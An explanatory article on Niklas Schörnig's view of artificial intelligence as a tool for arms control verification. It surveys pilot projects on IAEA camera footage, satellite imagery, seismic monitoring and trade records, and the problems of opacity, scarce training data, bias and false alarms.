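# Niklas Schörnig on artificial intelligence as a tool for arms control verification

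## What is arms control verification, and what did Schörnig add to the debate about AI?

In arms control, states agree to limit, ban or disclose certain weapons or military activities. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps such an agreement. Inspectors visit missile bases, analysts compare satellite photographs, and scientists monitor for tremors from nuclear tests. Much of the work is searching through large amounts of ordinary material for the few signs that matter. Niklas Schörnig, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), has asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could do some of that searching.

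Schörnig treats the question most fully in a 2022 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as an Arms Control Tool*. His policy brief from the same year, *AI for Arms Control*, draws heavily on the chapter, according to his notes to the brief. The chapter is behind a paywall, so this account of his view relies on the brief's abstract and notes, the published descriptions of the book, and *Emerging Technologies*, a training unit he wrote with Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich.

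### How states check on one another

Most verification starts from a list. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that negotiators worked out in the 1980s, in which each side regularly declares its missiles, launchers and other items that the treaty limits. An item stays in the count until its owner destroys or converts it. Inspectors then visit, often at short notice so that the host has little time to prepare, and compare part of the list with what they find.

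Inspectors don't have to check every site to make cheating risky for a government. Suppose a country declares 100 sites and falsifies the figures for five of them, and inspectors pick ten sites at random each year. The chance that they visit at least one of the five is about 42 percent in the first year and about 80 percent over three years.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987 and in force from 1988 to 2019, combined several verification methods. Each side had to destroy all its ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. An accompanying memorandum named the missile bases and support facilities. Inspectors had access to these places, within agreed limits, and to the sites where each side eliminated its missiles. They could also X-ray a missile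 canister to identify the type of missile inside, but the two governments limited the machine's resolution so that it would not reveal sensitive design details. Lueck (2019) cites this case in *Machine Learning-powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*.

Between visits, each side monitored the other with its national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other remote systems. Older treaties relied on these alone. The partial test ban of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need. Both missile agreements of 1972 also relied entirely on national technical means. Even this kind of monitoring involves some cooperation, since the parties to most such treaties promise not to obstruct it, for instance by hiding objects from satellites.

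Remote sensing, or observation from a distance, can be international. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, a worldwide network of stations detects seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces. An international centre analyses the data and passes them to all the signatories, so a small state without its own satellites sees the same evidence as a large one.

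The longest-running checks are the safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare their material and facilities, and the agency checks the declarations with inspections, samples, seals and cameras. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency concentrated, in practice, on declared material at declared sites. The agency has since put much more effort into checking whether declarations are complete, as well as correct. Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors do not know in advance where to look. A machine that can go through large numbers of images or trade records looks most useful for this task.

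Ola Dahlman summed up the purposes of verification as "to detect, to deter and to build confidence" in the title of an article for *Arms control verification*, an issue of the journal of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Lueck explains how these purposes are connected. Early discovery of a breach leaves time for a diplomatic, economic or military response, and the prospect of that response discourages states from breaching the treaty. When inspectors find that everyone is complying, the parties gain confidence that the treaty protects them. A falsely accused state can use the same evidence to clear its name.

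Verification does not require certainty. In a preface from the 1980s, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called total certainty unobtainable and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. This is a sensible standard for AI too. A system that misses an occasional lorry may still be worth having if it reliably detects a new missile base.

### From expert systems to machine learning

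Optimism about verification technology is older than any serious proposal to use AI for verification. In *Verification technologies*, Jasani and Barnaby (1984) surveyed the existing technical means and made "the case for surveillance by consent", meaning monitoring to which the monitored state has agreed. According to the book's abstract, governments insisted on acceptable verification procedures but did nothing to formulate them. Schörnig cites the book in his brief, just before the work that introduced AI.

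That work is *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, which Allan Din edited for SIPRI in 1987. It appeared while the United States was pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence project in which planners expected computers to be essential. Din warned that military AI could lead to failures of control and accidental war, but he also thought it could strengthen arms control. The training unit's chapter *Arms control and EDT* (emerging disruptive technologies) describes the volume as having a whole chapter on AI as an arms control tool, which slightly understates its coverage. One of the volume's four parts deals with applications in arms control analysis. Its four chapters include one by Torleiv Orhaug on computers in monitoring and verification and one by Din on ARMCO-1, an expert system for nuclear arms control.

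An expert system is a program that applies rules people have written. To build one that finds missile launchers in aerial photographs, analysts would have to say what distinguishes a launcher from an ordinary heavy lorry, perhaps its length, the number of its axles and the shape of its shadow. Programmers would then turn each answer into an "if-then" rule. Anyone can read the rules and see why the program reached its result. But the program can deal only with what its makers foresaw, and experts cannot put into words how they do many tasks that involve seeing or hearing.

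Machine learning software derives its rules from example data. In supervised learning, developers might collect thousands of photographs, label each one "launcher" or "no launcher", and let the program adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. In unsupervised learning, the program sorts unlabeled data into groups by similarity. A program can also learn what a site normally looks like and flag anything unusual, which is useful for inspectors who have to watch the same facilities for years.

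The most successful methods use deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers. For images, the usual type is the convolutional neural network. In Lueck's description, an early layer compares the brightness of pixels to find edges, the next combines edges into corners and contours, and a later one combines contours into parts of objects. The model then gives probabilities, for example 72 percent for a person, 19 percent for an animal and 9 percent for a car.

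People decide how probable a violation must be before the system alerts them. If an inspectorate wants an alert whenever the probability of a launcher exceeds 30 percent, it will miss few launchers, but its analysts will have to check many lorries. At 90 percent, it will have fewer false alarms, cases that the system flags as a violation although there is none, but it will miss more launchers. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and the choice depends on how much harm a missed violation or a false accusation would do. A model that has fitted its training pictures too closely may also fail on a new landscape or in a different season.

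Nico Lueck (also spelled Lück), a former student of Schörnig's, wrote a 2019 report on machine learning and arms control that Schörnig calls one of the seminal texts on the subject. Lueck's argument for using machine learning in verification starts with the quantity of data. He quotes Robert Cardillo, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said in 2017 that it would take eight million analysts to analyse by hand the commercial satellite imagery expected over the next twenty years. Verification consists of collecting, processing and analysing data, and Lueck thinks machine learning can help with each of these. He bases this on prototypes that worked with satellite images, X-rays of freight containers and seismic records.

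He also argues that arms controllers could put machine learning to use before they had to deal with weapons that contain it, because the data for verification are already digital or follow a known pattern, whereas a weapon has to cope with a real and changing environment. This argument depended on conditions in 2019, when Lueck knew of no operational weapon that used machine learning. By 2022 armed forces were about to introduce AI in almost every branch, so the head start he hoped for was already shrinking. This weakens his argument about timing but not his case for using machine learning in verification.

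### The 2022 volume and Schörnig's place in it

Lueck called machine learning "part of the problem and part of the solution", a phrase that covers two separate subjects. AI can be a tool of arms control, as when an inspector uses it to search images, and it can also be something states want to control, as when they negotiate about autonomous weapons.

The second task is much harder, for reasons Lueck sets out. Negotiators have traditionally limited the number of missiles or aircraft, restricted what a weapon can do, or banned weapons that work in a certain way, such as anti-personnel mines. None of these methods works for software. The same program may run in a drone or an underwater vehicle. An update can add a forbidden function, and the owner can temporarily remove it for an inspection. Even if inspectors had the weapon, they would struggle to reconstruct the code and understand what the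 model has learned.

Lueck concludes that only development and use remain as points of control. For use, he cites a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for a "glass box". The state would keep a full record of each attack, and the box would store a time stamp and a short cryptographic code computed from the record. If anyone later changed a single bit of the record, the code would no longer match. Investigators could use this to check a suspicious attack afterwards, but not to learn beforehand what the weapon could do.

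Both subjects appear in *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Schörnig edited with Thomas Reinhold. Its subtitle refers to the "Janus-faced" nature of machine learning, after the two-faced Roman god. The book opens with a general introduction to AI and arms control, then covers particular fields of weapon technology, and ends with questions that cut across them. Schörnig's chapter, the fifth of fifteen, gives an overview of AI as a tool for arms control. It follows chapters on machine learning, the military reasons for wanting AI, and what different countries are building. Other contributors then discuss chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons one at a time. Reinhold's closing chapter, "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence", covers AI as the object of control.

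"Verification" has another meaning in the same book. Maaike Verbruggen's chapter, "No, Not That Verification", is about testing AI in weapon systems, where engineers use the word for checking that a system meets its specification. Both meanings apply when inspectors adopt AI, because someone then has to verify that their software meets its specification.

Schörnig studied military technology before he turned to AI as a tool for verification. He took his doctorate in 2005 with a dissertation on American defence industrial policy in the 1990s, and has been a senior researcher since that year at PRIF, a public-law foundation funded by the German federal government and the state of Hesse. He wrote about armed drones, and then about military AI more broadly in Schörnig (2018), *Artificial Intelligence in the Military*. Schörnig (2019), *Unmanned Systems*, treats robotics as a challenge for arms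 control, and a conference paper, Schörnig (2019), *Weapons Verification with High-Tech?*, considers how new technologies might help arms control.

By 2022, the idea of AI as an arms control tool was 35 years old, and Lueck had already surveyed the applications. Schörnig mainly added a more balanced view. In the abstract of his brief, he places AI in a line of aids that inspectors have adopted over the decades, after satellites, surveillance planes, better sensors and, more recently, uncrewed vehicles. He calls AI very promising but also more difficult than these earlier aids. He thinks exaggerated hopes and unjustified fears dominate the debate, and he wants to dispel the reservations by pointing to small projects that people have already carried out. The projects in his notes include some that classify photographs of nuclear facilities and use images taken from space to distinguish uranium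 mills from copper mills.

Such projects can show that a method works on a particular set of data, but not that a government would accept the result when the accused state disputes it. Opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a model gave a particular output, makes AI less suitable as a verification tool, much as it hampers attempts to control AI in weapons. Schörnig is more guarded on this point than his former student Lueck, who expected more accurate information to bolster trust between the parties to a treaty. The training unit, *Arms control and EDT*, describes AI as assisting human officials without replacing them, and expresses doubt that new technologies can make up for a lack of trust between states.

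## What could AI do for inspectors?

The IAEA already uses AI to review footage from its surveillance cameras and to find relevant items among the open sources it collects, such as news reports and technical papers. Most of the other uses that Schörnig and his sources describe are pilot projects or proposals. In nearly all of them, a program goes through more material than people could and gives an analyst a shorter list to check.

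### Camera footage

The IAEA installs cameras in nuclear facilities to record what happens to declared material between inspections. It now has more than 1,300 of them, according to *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), a chapter Schörnig co-wrote for the Friedensgutachten, the annual German peace report. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* that, at some facilities, an inspector needs several working days to review one month of footage.

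Their team, from the agency and two American national laboratories, trained a convolutional neural network to find spent fuel casks, the heavy containers in which operators move and store used reactor fuel. The network marks and labels each cask it detects in a camera image. An inspector can then go straight to those images and compare the casks' movements with what the operator declared.

The team hand-labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras in five facilities. It trained the network on about 1,900 of them and tested it on 475 others, chosen at random. On the test images, the network reached a mean average precision of 92.9 percent. This measure combines precision, the share of the network's detections that really are casks, with recall, the share of the casks in the pictures that it finds. It covers all alert thresholds, from lenient to strict, and a network would score 100 percent only if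 it found every cask without a false alarm. The score is not the percentage of pictures the network judged correctly.

Choosing the test images at random probably made the task easier than an inspector's real one. If pictures from the same camera ended up in both the training and test sets, the network had already learned from that room, its lighting and its casks. Images from a sixth facility would have been a harder test. But the team got nearly as good results with smaller training sets, which would save a lot of labelling.

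A cask detector also cannot detect anything other than casks. Gastelum, Smith and Hamel (2019), at Sandia National Laboratories, planned to test PredNet, a program that predicts the next picture from the previous ones. If the real picture differs sharply from the prediction, something unusual may have happened. They intended to try it on staged incidents and then under conditions typical of safeguards cameras, with grey-scale images and longer gaps between pictures. Thomas and colleagues had also begun experimenting with a network that flags unexpected behaviour, and called the early results promising.

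IAEA staff were optimistic even before the cask study appeared. In an internal poll from 2020, which the training unit cites, 86 percent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that AI would help with surveillance. By January 2025 it was doing so. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the IAEA's summary of a workshop with 30 outside experts, lists the review of footage among the tasks in which AI already makes the agency more effective and efficient. But it gives no figures for the hours saved or the events missed, so it is hard to judge how well the pilot's results have held up in daily work. The experts also suggested that the agency explore newer models, which handle pictures and text together, to detect unexpected movements, a wider problem that the cask detector had not solved.

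### Photographs and satellite images

The agency can install cameras only where a state lets it. For other places, its analysts have long used photographs from open sources. They came across the pictures while reading about a site or searched for them deliberately, as Gastelum and Shead (2017) explain in *Preliminary Application of Neural Networks to Support Assessment of Ground-Based Imagery*. Then people with smartphones began to post so many location-tagged photographs that nobody could review them all by hand.

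Gastelum and Shead trained a convolutional neural network to recognise cooling towers and the steam that rises from them. Steam suggests that a plant is operating. *Inferring the Operational Status of Nuclear Facilities with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), which Schörnig cites, reports an accuracy of more than 90 percent on photographs taken from the ground. The analyst would receive the relevant pictures, with the most useful ones first.

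The figure applies to recognising towers and plumes. Inferring that the plant is running is a further step, which requires knowing the date of the photograph. Some reactors have no cooling towers because they use river or sea water. Steam also doesn't show what the operators do with the fuel afterwards. The method could help check a state's claim that it has shut a reactor down, but it would be little help in finding a secret one.

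*Discriminating uranium and copper mills using Satellite imagery* (2017), another of the pilots in Schörnig's notes, was aimed more at finding undeclared activity. A uranium mill turns ore into yellowcake, the concentrate from which all later nuclear material comes, so a new mill may be an early sign of a nuclear programme. The same researchers had explained their reasoning in detail in a report, *Identification of Uranium Mill Sites from Open Source Satellite Images* (Chandrashekar, Sundaresan and Jasani, 2015). Bhupendra Jasani was also one of the two people who had made the case for "surveillance by consent" in 1984.

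They found that uranium mines have no distinctive appearance from above, but that the steps of milling do. They studied 13 mills around the world, mostly on Google Earth, and worked out which parts of each process an analyst could see:

- The clearest sign was a group of tanks that separate the dissolved uranium from solid waste. These were visible at 11 mills. One of the other two kept its tanks indoors, and the last used a different process.
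- All 13 mills dissolve the uranium out of the ore with acid or alkali, and each showed some trace of this step, such as sulphur heaps, acid tanks, chimneys or steam.
- Equipment for purifying the solution was identifiable at seven mills.
- Seven mills had recognisable tanks of ammonia, which operators use to turn the dissolved uranium back into a solid.

Some copper plants go through almost the same sequence as uranium mills, but at the end they recover the metal with an electric current, in a building with a characteristic look from space. Large copper mills also have smelters and are four to five times the size of uranium mills. Chandrashekar and colleagues arranged these observations in a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that an analyst answers while looking at the image.

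They then tried the rules on copper mills, including Nchanga in Zambia. One plant there, which processes waste from the main mill, closely resembles a uranium mill until the last step, but they could tell it apart by its electrical building. Olympic Dam in Australia, which produces both copper and uranium, was a weaker test because it was one of the 13 mills from which they had derived the rules. The rules do not apply where a company dissolves the uranium while it is still in the ground.

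The 2015 work used rules that people wrote and applied themselves, without machine learning, much as in the expert systems of the 1980s, and an analyst could defend each step of the result. Getting a neural network to do the task has been difficult. Avalos (2023) tried it with fewer than 500 satellite images of several types of nuclear site, from mines to reactors, and got about 40 to 50 percent right.

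Detecting change is a simpler task because the program does not have to identify objects. It aligns two images of the same place taken at different times and marks the differences. The training unit gives the expansion of bases as an example. The analyst decides whether a new rectangle is a missile shelter or a canteen. Snow, shadows and crops also change, so the program has to learn which differences to ignore. Satellites can now photograph almost any point on Earth every few hours, according to the Friedensgutachten chapter. More frequent images make change detection more useful and more necessary.

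Inspectors have used satellite images for decades, but automatic analysis of them is still unproven. The IAEA workshop advised the agency to develop its own tests to make sure that models for this task are reliable under the conditions of safeguards work.

### Seismic signals

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but so do earthquakes and quarry blasts. A single monitoring station records only when a wave arrived. To find out what happened, software has to group the signals from many stations by the event that caused them.

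It can do this by trying out explanations. The fastest seismic waves travel through the Earth's crust at up to about 8 kilometres a second. If an explosion happened at a particular place and time, a station 400 kilometres away should have recorded it after about 50 seconds, and one 800 kilometres away after about 100. The program compares these predictions with the recordings, moves the supposed explosion a little, and compares again. The best explanation accounts for the most signals, and an explanation is less likely if a station that should have picked up the wave didn't.

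Machine learning can help estimate, from past recordings, what simple physics doesn't determine, such as how often each station misses a weak signal or how much the local rock delays a wave. Schörnig's source for this use is a 2010 article by Russell, Vaidya and colleagues in *Spectrum*, the magazine of the test ban organisation. The analyst would receive a list of probable events, each with a time, a place and the signals that support it.

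Researchers at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that works on test ban monitoring, have since used the network's data to detect explosions in a war. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025) describes how the institute monitored the fighting in northern Ukraine in 2022 with a group of 24 seismometers at Malyn, north-west of Kyiv. Ukraine's National Data Centre operates them as part of the test ban network to detect nuclear tests thousands of kilometres away, but the software searched for explosions nearby. For each possible place and time of an explosion, programs of this kind shift the recordings by the expected travel times and add them up. If the place and time are right, the signals reinforce one another, while random noise mostly cancels out.

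Between 24 February and 3 November the system detected and located 1,282 explosions, or roughly five a day, in an area of about 300 by 220 kilometres. The team set a low threshold so that the system would miss few attacks, and removed false alarms partly by checking the results by hand. Some of the blasts in the region came from quarries. The team compared its results with the Live Universal Awareness Map, a website that uses AI to gather media reports of attacks and has people verify them. The two sources agreed well, but the seismic list also contained many attacks that no media report had mentioned.

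Explosions also produce low-frequency sound, which travels at only about 0.34 kilometres a second. At a distance of 100 kilometres, the seismic wave would arrive after about 12 seconds and the sound almost five minutes later. The delay between them indicates how far away the explosion was. The team found this sound in about 30 percent of cases and could use it to narrow down the place and time of the explosion.

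Estimating the size of an explosion was harder. The strongest explosion the team could firmly link to an attack came from a missile strike on Chernihiv on 10 March 2022. The upper estimate of its power was too high for any known Russian conventional weapon, but the lower estimate was consistent with an Iskander missile carrying its largest warhead, which weighs 700 kilograms.

The Ukrainian project is good evidence that automatic monitoring works during a war. It is weaker evidence for machine learning, because the system adds up shifted recordings, which is ordinary signal processing and needs no training examples. The system also could not detect small explosions such as hand grenades, and its existing sensors covered the north and west of Ukraine much better than the front in the south and east.

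### Documents and trade records

States' declarations, technical papers and company records often reach an inspectorate as scans or PDF files. Before a computer can search or translate them, it has to extract the text in the right order. Schörnig explains in a note to his brief that conventional software struggles with columns and captions. If it reads straight across a two-column page, it may join half a sentence about a pump to half a sentence about a building. Trained software can follow the text correctly, so people don't have to reorder it themselves. He cites a 2017 study by Bast and Korzen, who compared methods for extracting text from PDF files. The training unit also mentions translation software, which would let inspectors assess documents in languages they can't read.

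Both ideas seem modest now that a language model can summarise a long report in another language. Participants in the IAEA workshop were more concerned with making such a model reliable. They discussed retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the agency's documents for passages relevant to a question. It passes these to the language model, which writes an answer with references. An analyst who asks which companies have supplied a certain type of pump can then check the answer against the cited invoice. The alternative is to train the model further on the agency's material, but this takes a lot of computing power and has to be repeated as the material changes.

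Even with retrieval, the model may answer when the search finds nothing relevant, and the experts considered plausible but false answers an unavoidable feature of language models. One remedy they suggested was to have a program check answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a company, a component and the plant that uses it. They also recommended smaller, older kinds of model for simple sorting and searching, because these are more transparent and sometimes perform better.

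Language models have improved a lot since that workshop in January 2025, and the remark there that AI does not reason but only generates patterns already sounds dated. The advice to link every answer to a document has held up better, because inspectors need evidence they can show to a government. At the time, the agency was already using AI to identify and rank open-source information, but many of the ideas for language models were still suggestions to explore or test.

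Others had wider hopes for these models. In April 2025, the journal of the Arms Control Association (2025) published an article by Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng on how large language models could reduce the risks from weapons of mass destruction. It appeared with a call for new rules that would treat the AI industry's effects on international security as a global externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the industry.

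The training unit, which credits the idea to Lueck, suggests searching trade data for clues to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A program could learn what each company normally buys and flag a small textile firm that suddenly orders high-grade vacuum pumps. The customs officer or inspector would get a list of unusual orders, most of them probably innocent. An unusual order can justify asking the state concerned about it, but it rarely proves what the buyer intends.

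### Landmines

The training unit also uses Lueck's example of landmine detection. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio waves into the soil and records the echoes from buried objects, which include stones, roots and scrap metal as well as mines. A model trained on examples can estimate which echoes come from mines and give the deminer a map of places to examine.

A missed mine may kill someone, while a false alarm means some unnecessary digging. A sensible threshold for flagging a possible mine would therefore be far lower than in a search through satellite images, and the software would save less work. Deminers might still use it to decide where to start. The training unit presents both mine detection and the trade data search as possible applications.

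### A ceasefire in Ukraine

The most ambitious recent proposals would combine several of these methods to monitor a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran a monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. According to Dando and colleagues, about 700 civilian monitors covered some 15,000 square kilometres along a 420-kilometre contact line. They had drones, cameras and satellite images, but these left gaps. Snipers shot out cameras, and the parties were suspected of timing some activities for when no satellite was overhead.

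A new mission would have much more to watch. In *Enabling Peace*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Kemp (2026) expects a line of more than 1,000 kilometres and a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. The buffer zone alone would be as large as the whole area of the OSCE mission. Kemp proposes overlapping layers of equipment, with satellites and long-range drones above, cameras on masts and tethered balloons, radar along the coast, and sensors on the ground. If one layer fails in bad weather or under attack, another may still work.

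Dando and colleagues would use seismic and acoustic sensors for basic coverage. These can sit in bunkers or basements far from the front, and good instruments cost about 10,000 to 20,000 dollars each. Fibre-optic cables around a weapons store could detect vehicles or even footsteps, though this technique is less mature. If the sensors detected a large explosion, the mission could learn its time and place within minutes, whereas between 2014 and 2022 it often had to send people to examine the crater.

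AI has only a small part in these plans. Kemp suggests it could help a central office combine information from all the sensors and monitors. If a seismic station, a drone and a village patrol all reported the same explosion, for example, software could group the three records as one incident and pass it to an analyst. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as a violation, since Kemp thinks reporting every burst of small-arms fire would be unworkable. Kemp also mentions AI in connection with a scheme to identify authorised drones by a changing digital signature, but that scheme depends on cryptography and a shared register and would need little or no machine learning.

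Kemp's plan would keep human monitors on the ground, partly because residents who have lived with attack drones for years may also fear the monitors' drones. Monitors can talk to residents and local commanders and learn things that sensors don't record.

The Friedensgutachten chapter reports that the first AI systems have already been used in ceasefire monitoring or peace missions. It cites examples collected by Fabian Unruh and Malte Göttsche in the CNTR Monitor, a PRIF publication on technology and arms control to which Schörnig also contributed. However, the chapter predicts that AI will take on a central role in analysing verification data only in the future.

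## Can inspectors and states trust the output of an opaque system?

The main objection to AI in verification is that if a model flags a building as an undeclared nuclear plant, the accused government will ask why, and the inspectors may have no good answer. Schörnig and Sauer explain in their training unit that a model's output depends heavily on its training data, and that it is still an open question whether states would accept an analysis based on "opaque" algorithms.

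Older kinds of evidence were easier to defend. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried fewer warheads. They could do this by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. Both governments understood the physics and could repeat the measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that in traditional verification generally, trained experts can check physical measurements independently against objective standards, and that AI systems have no equivalent. But the paper is about controlling military AI. The contrast is less sharp when AI is only an inspector's tool, because a satellite image is still a physical measurement even if a model interprets it.

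A system can also be opaque without being secret. If inspectors published all the millions of numbers inside an image network, the accused state still could not tell from them why the network raised an alarm. How much this matters depends on the task. When a model finds a fuel cask in camera footage, it only saves time, because an inspector can look at the picture and use that as the evidence. But when a model turns hundreds of trade records into a single suspicion score, nobody can check the score at a glance.

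### Too few violations to learn from

Supervised learning needs many labelled examples, and real violations are rare. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, explain that suitable satellite images are scarce because there are few historical cases, the pictures may be sensitive, and states can take many routes to a weapon. Ordinary images are much easier to get. The IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, compared with 556 in 2017, but experts still have to label each one before a model can learn from it.

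Surveillance cameras have the same problem. The IAEA's report *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2020) describes most footage as static, with few events of interest. Much of it is also confidential, and the IAEA had no standard agreement with states on using it to develop algorithms.

The shortage makes testing harder too. If developers set aside ten known violations for a test, a model that detects only 74 percent of violations would still find all ten about one time in twenty. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model detects at least 95 percent of violations, developers would need to test it on 59 known violations, and it would have to find every one. Fewer than 59 secret enrichment plants are known from the history of nuclear safeguards.

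Simulation can supply missing data where the physics is well understood. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, describes how researchers use it for spent reactor fuel, which emits gamma rays and makes the surrounding water glow. They can calculate both effects to generate training and test data. The resulting models were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, though not accurate enough to work autonomously. No such calculation can predict how a government would disguise a secret plant, so a simulation of one shows only what its designers expect a violation to look like.

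Developers can train a model without examples of violations by showing it normal activity and having it flag anything else. But Saimir Baci, who had worked on self-driving cars, told the 2020 workshop that algorithms struggle to tell a true anomaly from a new kind of normal behaviour. A new crane in a storage hall might be part of an attempt to remove fuel, or the operator might have replaced the old one.

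### Bias and deception

Biased training data could make a model treat countries unequally even if nobody intended it. If most of the known secret sites in its training set were in deserts, the model might learn to treat desert terrain as a sign of a secret site. An average false alarm rate of 2 percent could then hide a rate of 1 percent in one group of countries and 3 percent in another. The second group would face three times as many false alarms for the same number of sites. Parada and colleagues point out that the IAEA must ensure its methods are technically sound and unbiased. To do this, it would need to measure error rates separately for different regions and types of facility.

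Collecting training data through field trials in supportive states, an idea from the 2020 workshop, could make this problem worse. The model would learn what normal work looks like in those states and might flag facilities elsewhere as unusual.

Inspected states may also try to deceive the model. A state that knows the model looks for a certain group of tanks can put a roof over them. With a copy of the software, it could photograph its own site, change the camouflage and repeat the test until the software no longer raised an alarm. Parada and colleagues also warn that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate someone else. They give an older example from Sweden, where a state agency edited aerial photographs to cover a government headquarters with trees and fields. AI can help find such forgeries, but a detector trained on known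 forgeries may miss those made with a new technique.

A more general worry is that AI will help those who hide weapons programmes more than those who look for them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* explores this with a mathematical model in which AI drives rapid growth in technologies useful for acquiring weapons, while detection improves in steps. In the model, it becomes less certain whether anyone would detect a programme. This result is a reason to invest in detection, but it depends on the growth patterns the researchers assumed.

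### Who builds and tests the model?

A government that distrusts a finding will also ask who made the software. For example, American national laboratories helped to develop the IAEA's cask detector. A state in conflict with Washington might use this to dispute the detector's findings, though it is no reason to think the detector is biased. The 2026 Friedensgutachten chapter, which Schörnig wrote with ten other researchers, advises states that want to shape future verification systems to invest early, because catching up later would be hard. It also recommends that Europe invest in AI monitoring tools it can develop and use on its own. Such tools would make European governments less dependent on others, but Russia and Europe would have equally little reason to trust each other's models.

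Independent testing could help if testers knew how to do it. In his policy brief, Schörnig cites Maaike Verbruggen's 2022 chapter on AI in weapon systems, whose subtitle refers to "The problems with Testing, Evaluation, Validation and Verification". Testers can check an expert system's rules one by one, but a learned model responds to more combinations of pixels than anyone could list, so they can test it on only a sample. Good results apply to conditions similar to those in the sample.

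Armed forces have the same difficulty. The US Department of Defense guidebook *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems and that the methods are still emerging. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and continuing to evaluate the system as developers refine it. If an inspectorate followed this advice, a state's approval of one version of a model could not simply carry over to the next.

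The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to complement physical tests. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a small change in brightness can never change the model's answer from "launcher" to "no launcher" for a given set of images. But they cannot prove that the model recognises launchers in general, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a launcher looks like.

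### Why most alarms can be false

Sokolov names accuracy and false alarms as the problems common to AI for spent fuel and AI for video surveillance. Even a model that performs well in tests can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspectorate monitors 10,000 sites, of which 10 are in breach of a treaty. Its model catches 95 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other sites. On average, it will raise 9.5 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so fewer than 5 percent of its alarms will be real.

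The inspectorate then adds a second check, which passes 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. If this check is independent of the first, about 8.6 true and 10 false alarms remain, and the share of real ones rises to about 46 percent. But if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, much of the benefit disappears:

| Second check | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
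|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Independent; passes 5% of false alarms | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Fooled by many of the same features; passes 50% of false alarms | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| A reviewer who approves every alarm | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |

A second model trained on the same pictures would probably resemble the third row. If the first model mistook the shadow of a water tower for a missile, the second might make the same mistake. Images from a different kind of sensor, a trade record or a site visit would be a better check, because a misleading shadow would not affect them.

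AI can still be useful in this illustration despite its errors. The model reduces 10,000 sites to about 210, and an independent check reduces those to about 19, which is few enough to investigate properly. However, the two steps together miss about 1.5 of the 10 breaches, compared with 0.5 for the model alone. A site flagged by both steps has a 46 percent chance of being a real breach, which is a good reason to ask questions but weak grounds for an accusation.

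Negotiators faced a similar problem in the dispute over test ban inspections. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. An inspection could settle a doubtful case, but it also gave the visitors an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. At seven inspections a year, checking the 210 alarms in the illustration would take 30 years, while checking 19 would take less than three. Inspectors therefore need to reduce false alarms before they ask for access, and governments still have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept.

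### The case for the machine

Human judgment is also partly opaque. An experienced analyst may recognise a suspicious building without being able to say why. Analysts may also be tired or expect the worst of a particular country. The training unit suggests that AI could make arms control more objective by reducing human error and prejudice. A model can apply the same threshold every time, and inspectors can rerun it on old cases to measure its errors, which is difficult to do with a person. But consistency helps only if the model has learned the right thing. A bias in shared software affects every case it is used on, rather than only the cases one analyst handles.

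Support for AI among people familiar with safeguards looks strong, though the usual evidence for it is thin. The training unit describes 86 percent of respondents to the IAEA's 2020 poll as confident, but according to the workshop report, they were asked whether they were optimistic. Thirty-three percent answered "very much so" and 53 percent "somewhat". The organisers had scheduled five minutes for the poll, after a session on the subject. Outside experts and observers joined agency staff in the discussions (Haddal, Rissanen and colleagues, 2020, *Emerging Technologies Workshop 2020*), so the result may not represent inspectors' views.

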